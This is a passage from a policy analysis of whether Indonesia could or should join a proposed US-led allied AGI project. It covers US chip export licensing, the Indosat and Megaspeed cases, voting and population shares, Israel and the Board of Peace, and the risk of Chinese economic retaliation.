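The supplier also has to investigate the data centre's customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that BIS will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use if the operator can't or won't say who owns those customers. A customer from a third country counts towards the limit if it trains models for a Chinese company. The duty continues after delivery, so an operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs authorisation for chips it already owns. Data centres that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a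 licence.

The worldwide control has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or videos for users, provided the supplier reports to BIS. It would let ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, use rented chips to choose videos but not to train a chatbot. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, is reassured by this, and says in Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) that most AI services the public uses are outside the rule's scope. She is right about the services, but a company that wants to send new chips to an Indonesian operator still needs the other licence, which the exception doesn't cover.

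### The Indosat deal of 2025

The worldwide control targets arrangements like one that The Wall Street Journal described in November 2025. It reported that a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, was renting about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta from Indosat. If those chips had a TPP of 36,000 each, their total was about 83 million, nearly seven times the new threshold.

The companies defended the deal. INF Tech said its research had no military use, Nvidia said it vetted its partners, and Indosat said it followed the rules and treated its foreign customers alike. The report did not show that any of the chips had gone to China.

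The deal was lawful on the usual reading of the rules at the time. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that suppliers needed a licence to export chips to about 40 countries, which did not include Indonesia, and to export them anywhere to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Indosat was an Indonesian buyer. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in other countries, including Southeast Asian ones.

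In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). A supplier who saw the red flag had to investigate it, but the warning did not ban the supply.

BIS now reads the old rules more strictly, asserting that they always covered chips "for" a Chinese company even when someone else bought them, including when the Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. It has told companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about these earlier deals contestable. Whether the claims affect the Indosat deal would depend on how much of the data centre INF Tech rented and whether a court accepted BIS's reading.

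Indosat's ownership may also raise questions. CK Hutchison, a Hong Kong conglomerate, became one of its main owners in a 2022 merger, and American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Ooredoo has the larger stake, so Indosat is probably not a Chinese company under the rule, but an American official reviewing an application from Zankore would still want to see the shareholder list.

### How BIS judges an application

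BIS will decide applications for Indonesia case by case. According to the National Law Review, it will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. Applicants do not control the last two, so a careful Indonesian data centre could be refused a licence because its government's export controls are weak.

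Some countries have better terms than Indonesia. According to A&O Shearman, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes it will approve exports to the United Arab Emirates and to two groups of countries that include several Gulf states. It presumes it will refuse most exports to China, but since January it has considered certain chips case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). On paper, then, Indonesia's applications for the best chips face the same case-by-case standard as China's for weaker ones, although an Indonesian applicant should do better in practice.

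Indonesia starts with a disadvantage on export controls. Maria Monica Wihardja, a fellow at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, says in CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* that the country is the only one of the four Southeast Asian countries on the list without a dedicated system for controlling strategic goods. It relies on customs, trade and industry rules, so a company that re-exported a chip might face no clear penalty. The government told CNA it was drafting a framework.

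A strong export control law would let Indonesia license re-exports itself, punish companies that sent chips to China and give BIS evidence about suspicious shipments. The ART includes similar duties but is not in force. Such a law should improve each application, but Malaysia's experience suggests that it would not remove Indonesia from the list. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for every export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025). BIS still listed Malaysia sixteen months later.

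This may be because export laws deal with only half of the problem. A Chinese customer can use a chip in Jakarta remotely, without the chip leaving Indonesia. To address that, Indonesia would have to make data centres check who their customers are and how those customers use the compute. Hafid has urged operators to do both, but she has not announced a legal duty or a penalty.

In a case that is already testing cooperation on enforcement, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has asked Indonesian police to help trace Nvidia chips bought by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026) cites a Straits Times report that police searched the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary and found server racks but no AI chips. The police confirmed the FBI's request but said they had not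 carried out any searches in the case. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Megaspeed on its Entity List in late November, so suppliers now need a licence to send it controlled American goods.

If Indonesia fails that test, it could face penalties that go beyond chips. BIS intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and a lower export-control status among the possible penalties. Import restrictions would put Indonesia's exports to the United States at risk.

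### Singapore's place on the list

Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, signed the group's San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The next day BIS announced that chips for Singapore would need a licence. Singapore's government said it was discussing the scope of the restrictions with American officials and looking for ways to give Singaporean companies trusted access to chips.

| Country | Pax Silica | Export control law | On the November 2026 list |
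|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Founder | In force | Yes |
| Malaysia | Not a signatory | In force | Yes |
| Thailand | Not a signatory | Not fully implemented | Yes |
| Indonesia | Apparently not a signatory | In preparation | Yes |
| Philippines | Signatory | In force | No |

Membership probably doesn't explain why the Philippines is not on the list, since Singapore has the same two advantages and is on it. More likely, BIS listed the places where Chinese companies were renting or buying large numbers of chips, and the Philippines has few AI data centres. Signing Pax Silica would therefore not secure chips for Indonesia, though it might help a little with the foreign policy part of an application.

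The United Arab Emirates has got better terms than Singapore through its own dealings with Washington. A separate American rule in July 2026 gave it favourable treatment, and transactions that involve only approved entities need no licence. Indonesia has less money to invest than the Emirates, so it would have to offer something else for similar terms, such as inspections or the minerals deals Washington has asked for.

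An allied AGI project might reserve chips for its members more explicitly. The Biden administration came close to this in January 2025 with a rule that the Trump administration never enforced and has now rescinded. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), 18 allies could buy chips without limit, while most other countries had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 49,000 H100s. The 18 included all eight countries that Forethought proposes as founding members alongside the United States, but not Singapore or Indonesia.

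Indonesia no longer faces a cap like that, but it has no guaranteed allowance either. Zankore's first stage could need more than four times the old default cap, and BIS could approve all of the chips it needs or none. The right to buy chips, which Forethought's draft treaty gives every member, might therefore interest Indonesia more than a few votes.

### A host that imports its chips

The rule disrupted business before BIS had decided any known Indonesian application. In late November, Nvidia told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop sending its chips to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to the Financial Times story in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Zankore, which has a large loan to buy Nvidia chips and has Nvidia as a shareholder, may therefore have to wait for deliveries.

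Nvidia's halt on server shipments may be short. Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático* relays a Wall Street Journal report that shipments should resume once Nvidia has tightened its checks on business partners in the region. But some distributors are going further than the law requires. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports that they have told customers they will not sell to companies that rent any compute to Chinese businesses, even below the threshold.

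Chinese demand helped pay for the data centre boom in Malaysia and Indonesia, so losing it would hurt both countries. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a report that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, dropped a $150 million deal to lease data centre capacity in Indonesia. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China got about 24% of its AI compute by renting it overseas. Much of that business now needs a licence to continue. If it ends, Indonesian operators would need other customers to fill the space.

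American companies could take over some of it, since they are exempt from the destination licence. Dyah Ayu, a researcher at the Jakarta think tank CELIOS, told CNA that she worried more about who would control the industry, because Indonesian operators might become mere customers of global providers. Even American investment is uncertain, because President Trump has threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad.

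Indonesia's land, power and position near Singapore attract data centre developers, but several neighbours offer similar advantages. A developer facing delays in Batam can consider Johor, or Manila if the problem is getting a US chip licence. Indonesian operators have no comparable choice of supplier for the best chips, and they will have to replace the ones they buy within several years. Indonesia imported $3.3 billion of semiconductors in the first seven months of 2026, according to The Business Times, though only some were for AI.

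The main alternative to Nvidia's chips is Huawei's Ascend line, which some Chinese developers will now use more. Ascend chips are less capable than Nvidia's best, and China needs most of them at home. BIS warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere risks violating American export rules, so an Indonesian data centre that switched to Huawei might make it harder for the rest of the industry to get American licences.

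Jakarta has responded by negotiating. In The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026), Hafid said that Indonesia's use of AI chips was lawful and that the country was both nonaligned and a friend of the United States. Ten days later she announced a common position across ministries, better governance of data centres, and talks with Washington about licences. None of these measures is retaliatory, whereas Indonesia defied the European Union over nickel when it was selling something Europe wanted.

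## Population, Islam and the claim to represent more people

Indonesia's minerals and data centres give it less bargaining power than its officials hope. The founders of an AGI project might still want Indonesia for its population, since an obvious objection to their plan is that nine rich countries would be deciding for everyone else.

A government that wanted to invite Indonesia could argue that the project would then represent more of humanity, that the largest Muslim-majority country would bring a perspective the founders lack, and that other developing countries would take Indonesia's entry as a sign that the project was worth joining. The claim about population is true but matters less than it seems to. The other two are harder to support.

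### From 9% of humanity to 13%

Forethought's nine founders have about 768 million people in 2026, and Indonesia has 288 million, according to Worldometer's *Population by country*, which uses United Nations data. INED's *All countries*, from the French demographic institute, gives the UN's world total for the same year as 8,301 million. The founders' share of the world's population, without and with Indonesia, is therefore:

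768 ÷ 8,301 = 9.3%

(768 + 288) ÷ 8,301 = 12.7%

These figures are 2024 UN projections, but an error of a few million people would hardly change the result. Admitting Indonesia would increase the population of the member states by more than a third. Among countries outside the founding group, only India and China would add more. India would add 17.8 percentage points of the world's population, compared with 12.1 for Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil combined. If the founders mainly wanted to increase the population they represent, they should invite India first.

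Indonesia's votes would not reflect its population, because votes in Forethought's plan follow equity.

| | Share of world population | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 52% |
| Other eight founders together | 5.0% | 15% |
| Indonesia, with only its free equity | 3.5% | 0.2% at most |
| Indonesia, if it also bought 1% | 3.5% | 1.2% |

Even in the last row, each American would have about 36 times as much voting weight as each Indonesian. A major decision requires two-thirds of votes, so the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points from other members, and Indonesia's 1.2 points would be less than a tenth of that. The project could truthfully say that 13% of humanity lived in its member states, but Indonesians, who would account for 3.5 points of that share, would have almost no effect on its decisions.

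The founders could change this without giving Indonesia free equity by adding a population test for major decisions. The Council of the European Union has such a test, and passes most laws only if at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote in favour. Indonesians would be 27% of the people in a ten-country project, so under a similar rule Indonesia and Japan could together block a change to the AI system's values. Washington would probably resist this, but without something like it, admitting Indonesia would mostly just make the project look more representative.

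### Does Indonesia speak for Muslims?

None of the nine founders has a Muslim majority. Indonesia had 239 million Muslims in 2020, more than any other country, but Pakistan had 227 million and India 213 million (Hackett 2025, *Islam was the world's fastest-growing religion from 2010 to 2020*). The Pew Research Center, which published those figures, estimates that Indonesia has around 12% of the world's Muslims. About seven in eight Muslims live in other countries and have not chosen Indonesia's government to represent them.

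The 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC) would be the natural body to give Indonesia such a mandate. Indonesia is its most populous member and hosted a special summit on Palestine in 2016, but it has never led the organisation as Saudi Arabia, which hosts the OIC's headquarters, often has. No Indonesian served as secretary-general in the OIC's first fifty years. Indonesia attended the founding conference in 1969 but did not at first sign the charter, because its constitution does not make it an Islamic state.

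Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Kazakhstan, all Muslim-majority countries, already belong to Pax Silica, a US-led AI group. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that the UAE worked to influence the group's rules before they were settled. The UAE also proposed a system for verifying where advanced American chips are and who is using them.

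These three countries together have about 36 million people, an eighth of Indonesia's population, so Pax Silica still lacks a large Muslim-majority country. But it does not choose members by population. Helberg, who leads it, calls it a "coalition of capabilities" in which industrial strengths drive membership, according to The American Bazaar.

Indonesia could add independent Muslim organisations with mass membership, which the Gulf monarchies can't easily supply. Nahdlatul Ulama (NU) and Muhammadiyah each have tens of millions of followers, run schools and universities, and publicly disagree with the government. Either would be unlikely to write, as the Emirati diplomat Almheiri (2026) does in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*, that its country is "all in on the United States" in AI.

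In September 2023, a national conference of NU scholars ruled that Muslims should not rely on an AI system's answers to religious questions, because nobody can guarantee that the answers are correct. Muhammadiyah's leaders have mostly treated AI as a useful tool, especially in education, but one that should not replace human moral judgement. Neither organisation is known for a position on who should own or govern AGI.

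The NU ruling could affect how an AGI project designs its models. The founders might want a model to explain what different scholars have said and refer the user to a scholar, instead of issuing a ruling itself. But they could learn this by consulting NU, whether or not Indonesia bought a share. Membership would matter more if the other members wanted a model to do something that many Muslims strongly opposed, and Indonesia had enough votes to stop it.

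### Israel, the hard case

Indonesia has no diplomatic relations with Israel, and support for the Palestinians is one of the few foreign policy positions that nearly all Indonesian parties share. Israel is not among the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal, but it could apply to join later. It is a founding member of Pax Silica and will take part in joint working groups on protecting critical technologies, according to Israel National News. If an AGI project grew out of Pax Silica and Indonesia joined it, Indonesian officials would probably have to share technical information with Israeli ones.

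Prabowo has been more flexible about Israel than most Indonesian politicians. Ynet's *Indonesia prepares up to 8,000 troops for possible Gaza mission* notes that he is open to diplomatic relations if Israel recognises a Palestinian state. Qatar joined Pax Silica without diplomatic relations with Israel, four months after Israel bombed Hamas negotiators in Doha. Neither the lack of relations nor a recent attack therefore rules out joint membership.

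Indonesia has been much less flexible about admitting Israelis to its own territory. In 2023 FIFA took the men's Under-20 World Cup away from Indonesia after the governor of Bali refused to host the Israeli team. In October 2025 the government denied visas to Israeli gymnasts due to compete at the world championships in Jakarta. An AGI project holding meetings in Indonesia, or sending multinational inspection teams to data centres there, would need to settle in advance whether Israelis could take part.

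### The Board of Peace and the Gaza force

Indonesia has already joined one US-led body alongside Israel, the Board of Peace, which President Trump created to oversee the reconstruction of Gaza and later extended to other conflicts. On 21 January 2026, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers of UAE, Türkiye, Egypt, Jordan, Indonesia* (2026) announced a "shared decision" by Indonesia and seven other Muslim-majority countries to join.

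India's Ministry of External Affairs listed 26 members, including Indonesia and Israel, at the Board's first meeting in February. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are all proposed founders of the AGI project, attended only as observers. In this case Indonesia cooperated more closely with Washington than several of America's treaty allies did.

Indonesian officials argued that they had to be on the Board to defend the Palestinians, who had no representatives there. According to The Independent's *Indonesia readies up to 8,000 troops in first firm commitment to Gaza*, many Indonesians were not persuaded and suspected that Prabowo was trying to please Trump during the trade negotiations. A group of Muslim scholars and activists started a petition against joining, and critics also objected to the $1 billion that a permanent seat might cost. A seat on the board of Forethought's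 AGI project would cost about ten times as much.

The Board was also to have a military arm in Gaza, the International Stabilization Force. Prabowo had offered 20,000 or more peacekeepers in September 2025. By February 2026 the army was preparing up to 8,000, and officers said the troops would be engineers and medical staff. Ynet's *Indonesian peacekeepers are coming* reported that Indonesia would send a representative to the American command centre in Kiryat Gat, Israel, to discuss procedures with the Israeli army. Indonesia was to provide the force's deputy commander.

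After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Indonesia's main Islamic bodies disagreed about whether the country should stay on the Board of Peace. On 1 March the Indonesian Ulema Council, a leading clerical body, called on the government to leave. NU instead wanted Indonesia to use its position on the Board to press Israel and the United States to stop the violence, according to CNA's *Discussions with Board of Peace 'on hold' due to Iran war*.

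On 3 March Foreign Minister Sugiono announced that all discussions about the Board of Peace were on hold. Prabowo had just briefed former presidents and party leaders. One of them told reporters that Prabowo had called membership the strongest choice available but "not an ideal option", according to The Straits Times' *Indonesia pauses talks on Board of Peace amid Iran conflict*. Prabowo also promised Muslim leaders that he would withdraw if the Board no longer helped the Palestinians or served Indonesia's interests, according to a participant quoted in a government statement and relayed by the Palestinian newspaper Felesteen in *إندونيسيا تعلّق المحادثات بشأن "مجلس السلام"*.

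Later that month Indonesia halted the troop deployment but stayed on the Board. In October, after the UN special rapporteur Francesca Albanese urged Indonesia to reconsider its membership, the foreign ministry again presented membership as a way to support Palestine (Antara News, *Indonesia's BoP membership aims to support Palestine*, 2026).

On 29 November, Israel's Security Cabinet approved the force's entry into Gaza on a trial basis, with a mandate to disarm Hamas. Antara News' *Indonesia awaits ISF details before deciding on Gaza mission* (2026) reports that Arrmanatha Nasir, by then foreign minister, said Indonesia was still committed to the mission but needed to know its role and "what will be required of us". AsiaOne's *Indonesia awaits clarity after Israel approves limited Gaza force mission, minister says* (2026) adds that Indonesia's discussions about the Board were still on hold.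 As of 4 December, Indonesia has not decided what it will contribute.

The Board is good evidence that an Indonesian government can sit in the same organisation as Israel and survive the criticism, but weaker evidence that it would do so for AI. Prabowo could tell Muslim groups that his seat might help the Palestinians. An AGI project would give him no similar argument unless its rules limited military uses. Critics would probably cite reports that the Israeli army used AI to select targets in Gaza, and Prabowo would then have to explain why Indonesia was developing a more powerful system with Israel.

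The founders would also have to consider that Indonesia stopped participating within two months of joining, because of a war it had no part in starting, and that nine months later it had neither resumed nor left. The other members of an AGI project could carry on if Indonesia merely stopped attending meetings, but if it suspended inspections of its data centres during a Middle Eastern war, they could no longer check that it was keeping its promises.

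### What Indonesians think of the two powers and of AI

A late 2021 poll of 3,000 Indonesians by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives some idea of how the public would receive an invitation, although it did not ask about an AGI project. It found that 56% trusted the United States to some degree and 42% trusted China, both much lower than ten years earlier. 84% wanted Indonesia to stay neutral if the two countries went to war.

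The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore instead surveys officials, academics, businesspeople and others who follow regional affairs. In early 2025, 72% of its Indonesian respondents said that ASEAN should side with China if it had to choose between China and the United States. Across Southeast Asia, a narrow majority of respondents chose the United States. The survey had about 2,000 respondents, fewer than 200 per country on average, and they were not a random sample. The question also required a choice that most Indonesians in the Lowy poll did not want to make.

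Indonesians are enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 80% of Indonesians said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos interviewed only about 500 Indonesians, all online, so its sample was probably richer, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole.

An Indonesian president could therefore expect public support for access to advanced AI, but would find it harder to win support for a treaty that required Indonesia to take sides, particularly against China. All three surveys predate the Board of Peace and the war with Iran, which have probably not made Indonesians trust the United States more.

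### Would other developing countries follow?

Indonesia has sometimes persuaded its neighbours to adopt its ideas. It drafted the ASEAN Outlook on the Indo-Pacific, a statement of how the region should deal with rival powers, and ASEAN's leaders adopted a version in 2019 after more than a year of talks. The text calls for cooperation with everyone and favours neither Washington nor Beijing. Its adoption shows that Indonesia can lead its neighbours in staying out of blocs, as it did at Bandung, but is little evidence of whether they would join a bloc if Indonesia did.

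Other countries have also copied Indonesian policies that seemed to work. Zimbabwe banned exports of raw lithium in 2022 and Namibia did the same in 2023, both hoping to attract processing plants as Indonesia had by banning nickel ore exports. The Philippine Congress considered a similar ban on nickel ore but dropped it in 2025. These governments could study several years of Indonesian export figures before they acted. An AGI project could not show results that soon after Indonesia joined.

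There is less evidence that countries join organisations because Indonesia has joined them. Malaysia and Thailand expressed interest in BRICS before Indonesia did. Malaysia signed its trade agreement with the United States four months before Indonesia signed its own, the ART. Brunei and Vietnam followed Indonesia into WAICO, but so did Togo, Iran and Sudan, and China's recruitment explains all five signatures better than Indonesia's example does.

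The Gaza force is a more direct test of whether other countries follow Indonesia's example, because Indonesia was the first to announce that it was preparing troops. Ten months later, *ISF Board of Peace Mulai Dimobilisasi, Pelucutan Senjata Hamas Disorot* (Ariesta, 2026) reported that the force was beginning to mobilise after three countries had agreed to take part. Even if all three were countries other than Indonesia, that is a small response to a public pledge from the largest Muslim-majority country. The war with Iran also deterred other governments, so the case does not prove that Indonesia's example had no effect.

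Other countries would judge Indonesia's entry by why they thought it had joined. If it signed to escape a tariff or a chip shortage, its entry would only confirm that Washington had leverage over Jakarta. They would pay more attention if Indonesia had been free to refuse and had won terms that other countries also wanted, such as a population test for major decisions.

At a forum in Jakarta in November 2026, Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that Southeast Asian countries' leverage over AI lay in "the ability to say no", according to The Jakarta Post. She was talking about data and the AI industry in general, but a government that shared her view would want to know whether Indonesia could still refuse anything after joining the coalition. If it could not, Indonesia's entry might make other developing countries more cautious about joining.

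## Full membership, limited membership or staying outside

If invited, Indonesia could ask for everything a latecomer can get, ask for access without the most sensitive parts, sell the project something it needs, or stay outside and keep dealing with both powers. Its choice would depend mostly on how much membership added to what it could get without joining, and on how China responded.

### What each side gives, risks and can take back

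Full membership here means a seat on the board that Forethought proposes, plus the licensed copy of the model that Belfield proposes, held in an Indonesian data centre. These are the most a latecomer could hope for from the two proposals. Limited membership means paying to use the model over the internet, without a copy of the weights.

| Course | Indonesia gives | Indonesia receives |
|---|---|---|
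| Full membership | $10 billion or more; vetted staff and inspections; compliance with the project's trade rules | Votes, profits, the right to buy chips, a copy of the model |
| Limited membership | Fees; a promise not to train above the threshold; inspections | Online access and a small share of the profits |
| Supply contract | Metals, or land and power for data centres | An agreed quantity of compute or AI services |
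| Staying outside | Nothing | Whatever each power is willing to sell |

Full membership carries the largest risk for the coalition. If Indonesia left, the founders could shut down the licensed site, but they couldn't recall a copy that someone had already made. Leaving would also be expensive for Indonesia, which might not recover its investment and would lose AI-related trade with the members if it also lost good standing.

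Either side could end limited membership in a day, the founders by closing some accounts and Indonesia by stopping its payments. The coalition's main risk would be that Indonesian customers train a rival model on the answers they buy. Indonesia might even be able to continue AI-related trade with China, because Forethought's draft places the duty to end that trade on members. A non-member in good standing could still buy access and receive its small dividend, but it would have no vote.

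Indonesia could sign a supply contract without joining the treaty. The Australian company Firmus plans to run 170,000 Nvidia chips on Batam from early 2027, at a 360-megawatt campus for which Indonesia supplies the land and power (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*). If an AGI project built a campus with as many of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and reserved 5% of them for Indonesian users, those 8,500 chips could do the extra training for a large local-language model in about an hour and a half.

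The coalition would risk putting a valuable site in a country that has changed its export rules for foreign companies before, though it could limit the damage by keeping its best models elsewhere. Indonesia knows from Indosat that leaving such a contract early can be costly. Indonesia would also do better to take payment in chips installed in the country than in promises of access to models, because the US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign users of American models without notice.

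Indonesia would still have access to plenty of AI if it stayed outside. Chan argues in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* that most users in the region need models that are affordable, work in local languages and stay available, and that the most capable model may meet none of these needs. China is also offering the region more. Its upgraded free trade agreement with ASEAN, which has a chapter on digital trade, was due to take effect on 1 December. China and ASEAN have also named 2027 their year of AI cooperation, according to *US chip curbs cloud Southeast Asia's AI ambitions as China-ASEAN ties deepen*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

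If Indonesia stayed outside, it would pose no new security risk to the coalition, but Chinese companies would face less competition in its very large market. Indonesia would have no membership to withdraw from, but it would risk the founders later refusing it entry or demanding much more in return.

### What China could withhold

Excluding oil and gas, China bought $60.95 billion (25.5%) of Indonesia's exports from January to October 2026 and supplied $85.52 billion (43%) of its imports, according to JawaPos' *Surplus Perdagangan RI Tembus USD 12,26 Miliar, Ditopang Ekspor Nonmigas* (2026). The United States bought 11.9% of the exports and supplied 4.5% of the imports. Indonesia's dependence on the Chinese market is increasing, since sales to China grew by 16% from the same period of 2025, according to JawaPos' *Ekspor Indonesia Tumbuh 6,56% di 2026, Sektor Nonmigas Jadi Pendorong Utama*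 (2026). If sales continue at the same pace, the year's exports to China would equal about 5% of Indonesia's annual output.

Indonesia would probably find Chinese imports harder to replace than Chinese customers. Raw materials, components and machinery make up 91% of Indonesia's imports, so if China refused to sell some of them, Indonesian factories would have to find another supplier quickly or stop production.

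This would hurt China too. It sold Indonesia $24.6 billion more of these goods than it bought. It also takes more than 90% of Indonesia's nickel exports, according to Deng and Arifianto, and Chinese companies own most of the refineries. When China punished Australia in 2020, it restricted coal, barley and wine but spared iron ore, which its steelmakers needed. If it did the same to Indonesia, palm oil and coal would be more likely targets than nickel.

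China could more easily withhold investment. Deng and Arifianto say it might retaliate by cutting future investment if it thought Indonesia's trade deal with Washington threatened its interests. They rank China as Indonesia's third-largest source of foreign direct investment, behind Singapore and Hong Kong. Indonesia recorded about $8 billion from mainland China in 2024 and about as much from Hong Kong, and some of the money that arrives through Singapore is probably Chinese too.

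Prabowo witnessed the conclusion of four deals worth a total of $71.8 billion in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026. Antara News' *Indonesia, China seal US$71.8 billion in cooperation deals* (2026) gives the terms.

| Deal | Value | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Ten "smart cities", with a consortium led by a Shaanxi construction company | $50 billion | Memorandum |
| Laboratories, training and appliance factories, with the manufacturer Hisense | $10 billion | Investment commitment |
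| Infrastructure finance, with a consortium led by a Chinese state investment company | $10 billion | Partnership |
| Turning coal into ethanol, with Beijing Petrochemical Engineering | $1.8 billion | Memorandum |

Memoranda therefore account for $51.8 billion, or 72% of the total. The legal status of the other $20 billion is less clear. Okezone's *Presiden Prabowo Saksikan Kesepakatan Indonesia China Senilai Lebih dari Rp1.300 Triliun* (2026) describes the whole event as an exchange of memoranda and a strengthening of investment commitments. Neither report mentions a binding construction or loan contract, so the amount under signed contract could be zero.

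The total is also implausibly large. It equals about nine years of direct investment from mainland China at the 2024 rate, and is seven times the $10 billion of deals from Prabowo's first visit to Beijing as president, reported in Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *China, Indonesia seal $10B in deals across range of sectors* (2024). CNA's *Indonesia and China agree four strategic partnerships worth US$71.8 billion* quotes Rosan Roeslani, who heads the sovereign wealth fund Danantara, as saying that work on the smart cities will start early next year. If it does, the memorandum will begin to bring in money that Indonesia could lose.

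Until then, Indonesia would be wrong to count $71.8 billion as the price of joining an AGI project. But Beijing could use the memoranda to pressure Indonesia, because it could let them lapse without breaking any contract and deny that this was a punishment.

### Has Beijing punished anyone for joining a US technology group?

There is no clear case of China imposing a trade or investment penalty on a country for joining Pax Silica. Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that China said nothing about the group when the Philippines joined in April 2026, though it had just warned that military exercises there were "playing with fire". Chinese state media were harsher by July. Global Times' *Pax Silica only makes the Philippines a sacrificial pawn* presented the country's failure to win a UN Security Council seat as one of the consequences, but it didn't announce or threaten a trade measure.

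China's embassy in Manila warned earlier in the year that damaged relations could cost "millions of jobs". According to Cebu Daily News' *China*, the warning was about senators who wanted to expel a Chinese diplomat, not about AI. The Philippines is also less exposed than Indonesia. In 2025, China bought 11% of its exports and supplied 28.6% of its imports.

Beijing's response to the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 was also only verbal. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said that countries should not form "exclusive groupings" in AI (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

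China has complained more formally about trade agreements. In July 2025 its commerce ministry said it would "resolutely counter" any party that made a deal at China's expense, according to Porylo, in *China Assessing U.S./Vietnam Deal*. Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with Washington that October. Chinese officials then told Malaysia they had "grave concerns", and Malaysian officials explained the agreement's text to them, according to Bloomberg's *China Demands Malaysia, Cambodia Clarify US Trade Deals* (2025). Xinhua's *China voices serious concerns over Malaysia-US reciprocal trade deal* (2025) adds that China welcomed agreements that settled trade disputes as long as they did not harm its interests. No penalty is known to have followed, and eight months later Malaysia helped found WAICO.

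Indonesia accepted similar obligations to align with American economic security policy in February 2026, as ANU Southeast Asia Institute's *Southeast Asia confronts new and uncertain geoeconomic era* points out. Nine months later, Chinese companies made promises worth $71.8 billion in Shenzhen. Perhaps Beijing was waiting to see whether Indonesia would ratify the agreement, but so far signing it has done Indonesia no visible harm.

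This record is more reassuring about signing declarations than about joining an AGI treaty. China tends to punish acts that it thinks harm its security. When South Korea agreed in 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile defence system, China responded by stopping group tours to South Korea and closing many of the Chinese shops of Lotte, which had provided the land. A project that built military AI and required its members to stop AI trade with China would resemble THAAD more than Pax Silica.

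Washington has threatened exclusion more openly. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement on AI. The draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," according to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides* reports that under the draft, countries could stay in Pax Silica only if they did not join China's organisation. Beijing replied that every country may choose its own partners.

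In January Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, had said he did not want a "purity test". The letter was only a draft, and Kazakhstan had already joined both organisations. But if an AGI project adopted the draft's rule, Indonesia would have to resign from WAICO before it could join. That public break with China would hurt Indonesia more than adding another membership would.

### The chance of success that makes joining worthwhile

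Suppose that joining adds a benefit B to whatever Indonesia would otherwise get, but only if the project succeeds, and costs C in lost Chinese business whether it succeeds or not. If p is the chance of success, joining is worth pB − C. Joining therefore pays only if:

p > C ÷ B

Nobody knows B or C, so all the values below are illustrative. The THAAD dispute gives a rough scale for C. In 2017 the Hyundai Research Institute estimated that it could cost South Korea about 0.5% of its annual output. The same share of Indonesia's output is $7 billion a year, or $14 billion if a dispute lasted two years. For B, suppose that membership raised output by 0.5% for ten years, which comes to $70 billion without growth or discounting. The last column uses a smaller B for readers who think outsiders would get most of the benefits anyway.

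| China's response | C | Break-even chance if B is $70 billion | Break-even chance if B is $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and a few cancelled projects | $5 billion | 7% | 25% |
| A boycott on the scale of THAAD for two years | $14 billion | 20% | 70% |
| A loss of 1% of output for five years | $70 billion | 100% | Joining never pays |

The answer depends heavily on B, which is easy to overestimate. B includes only what Indonesia would gain from membership beyond the paid access and small amount of equity it would get as a non-member in good standing. If Chan is right that cheap and dependable models matter more to the region than the best ones, the $20 billion column may be more accurate. A board seat makes the result worse. If it cost $10 billion and earned nothing back, the middle case in the $70 billion column would rise from 20% to 34% (24 ÷ 70).

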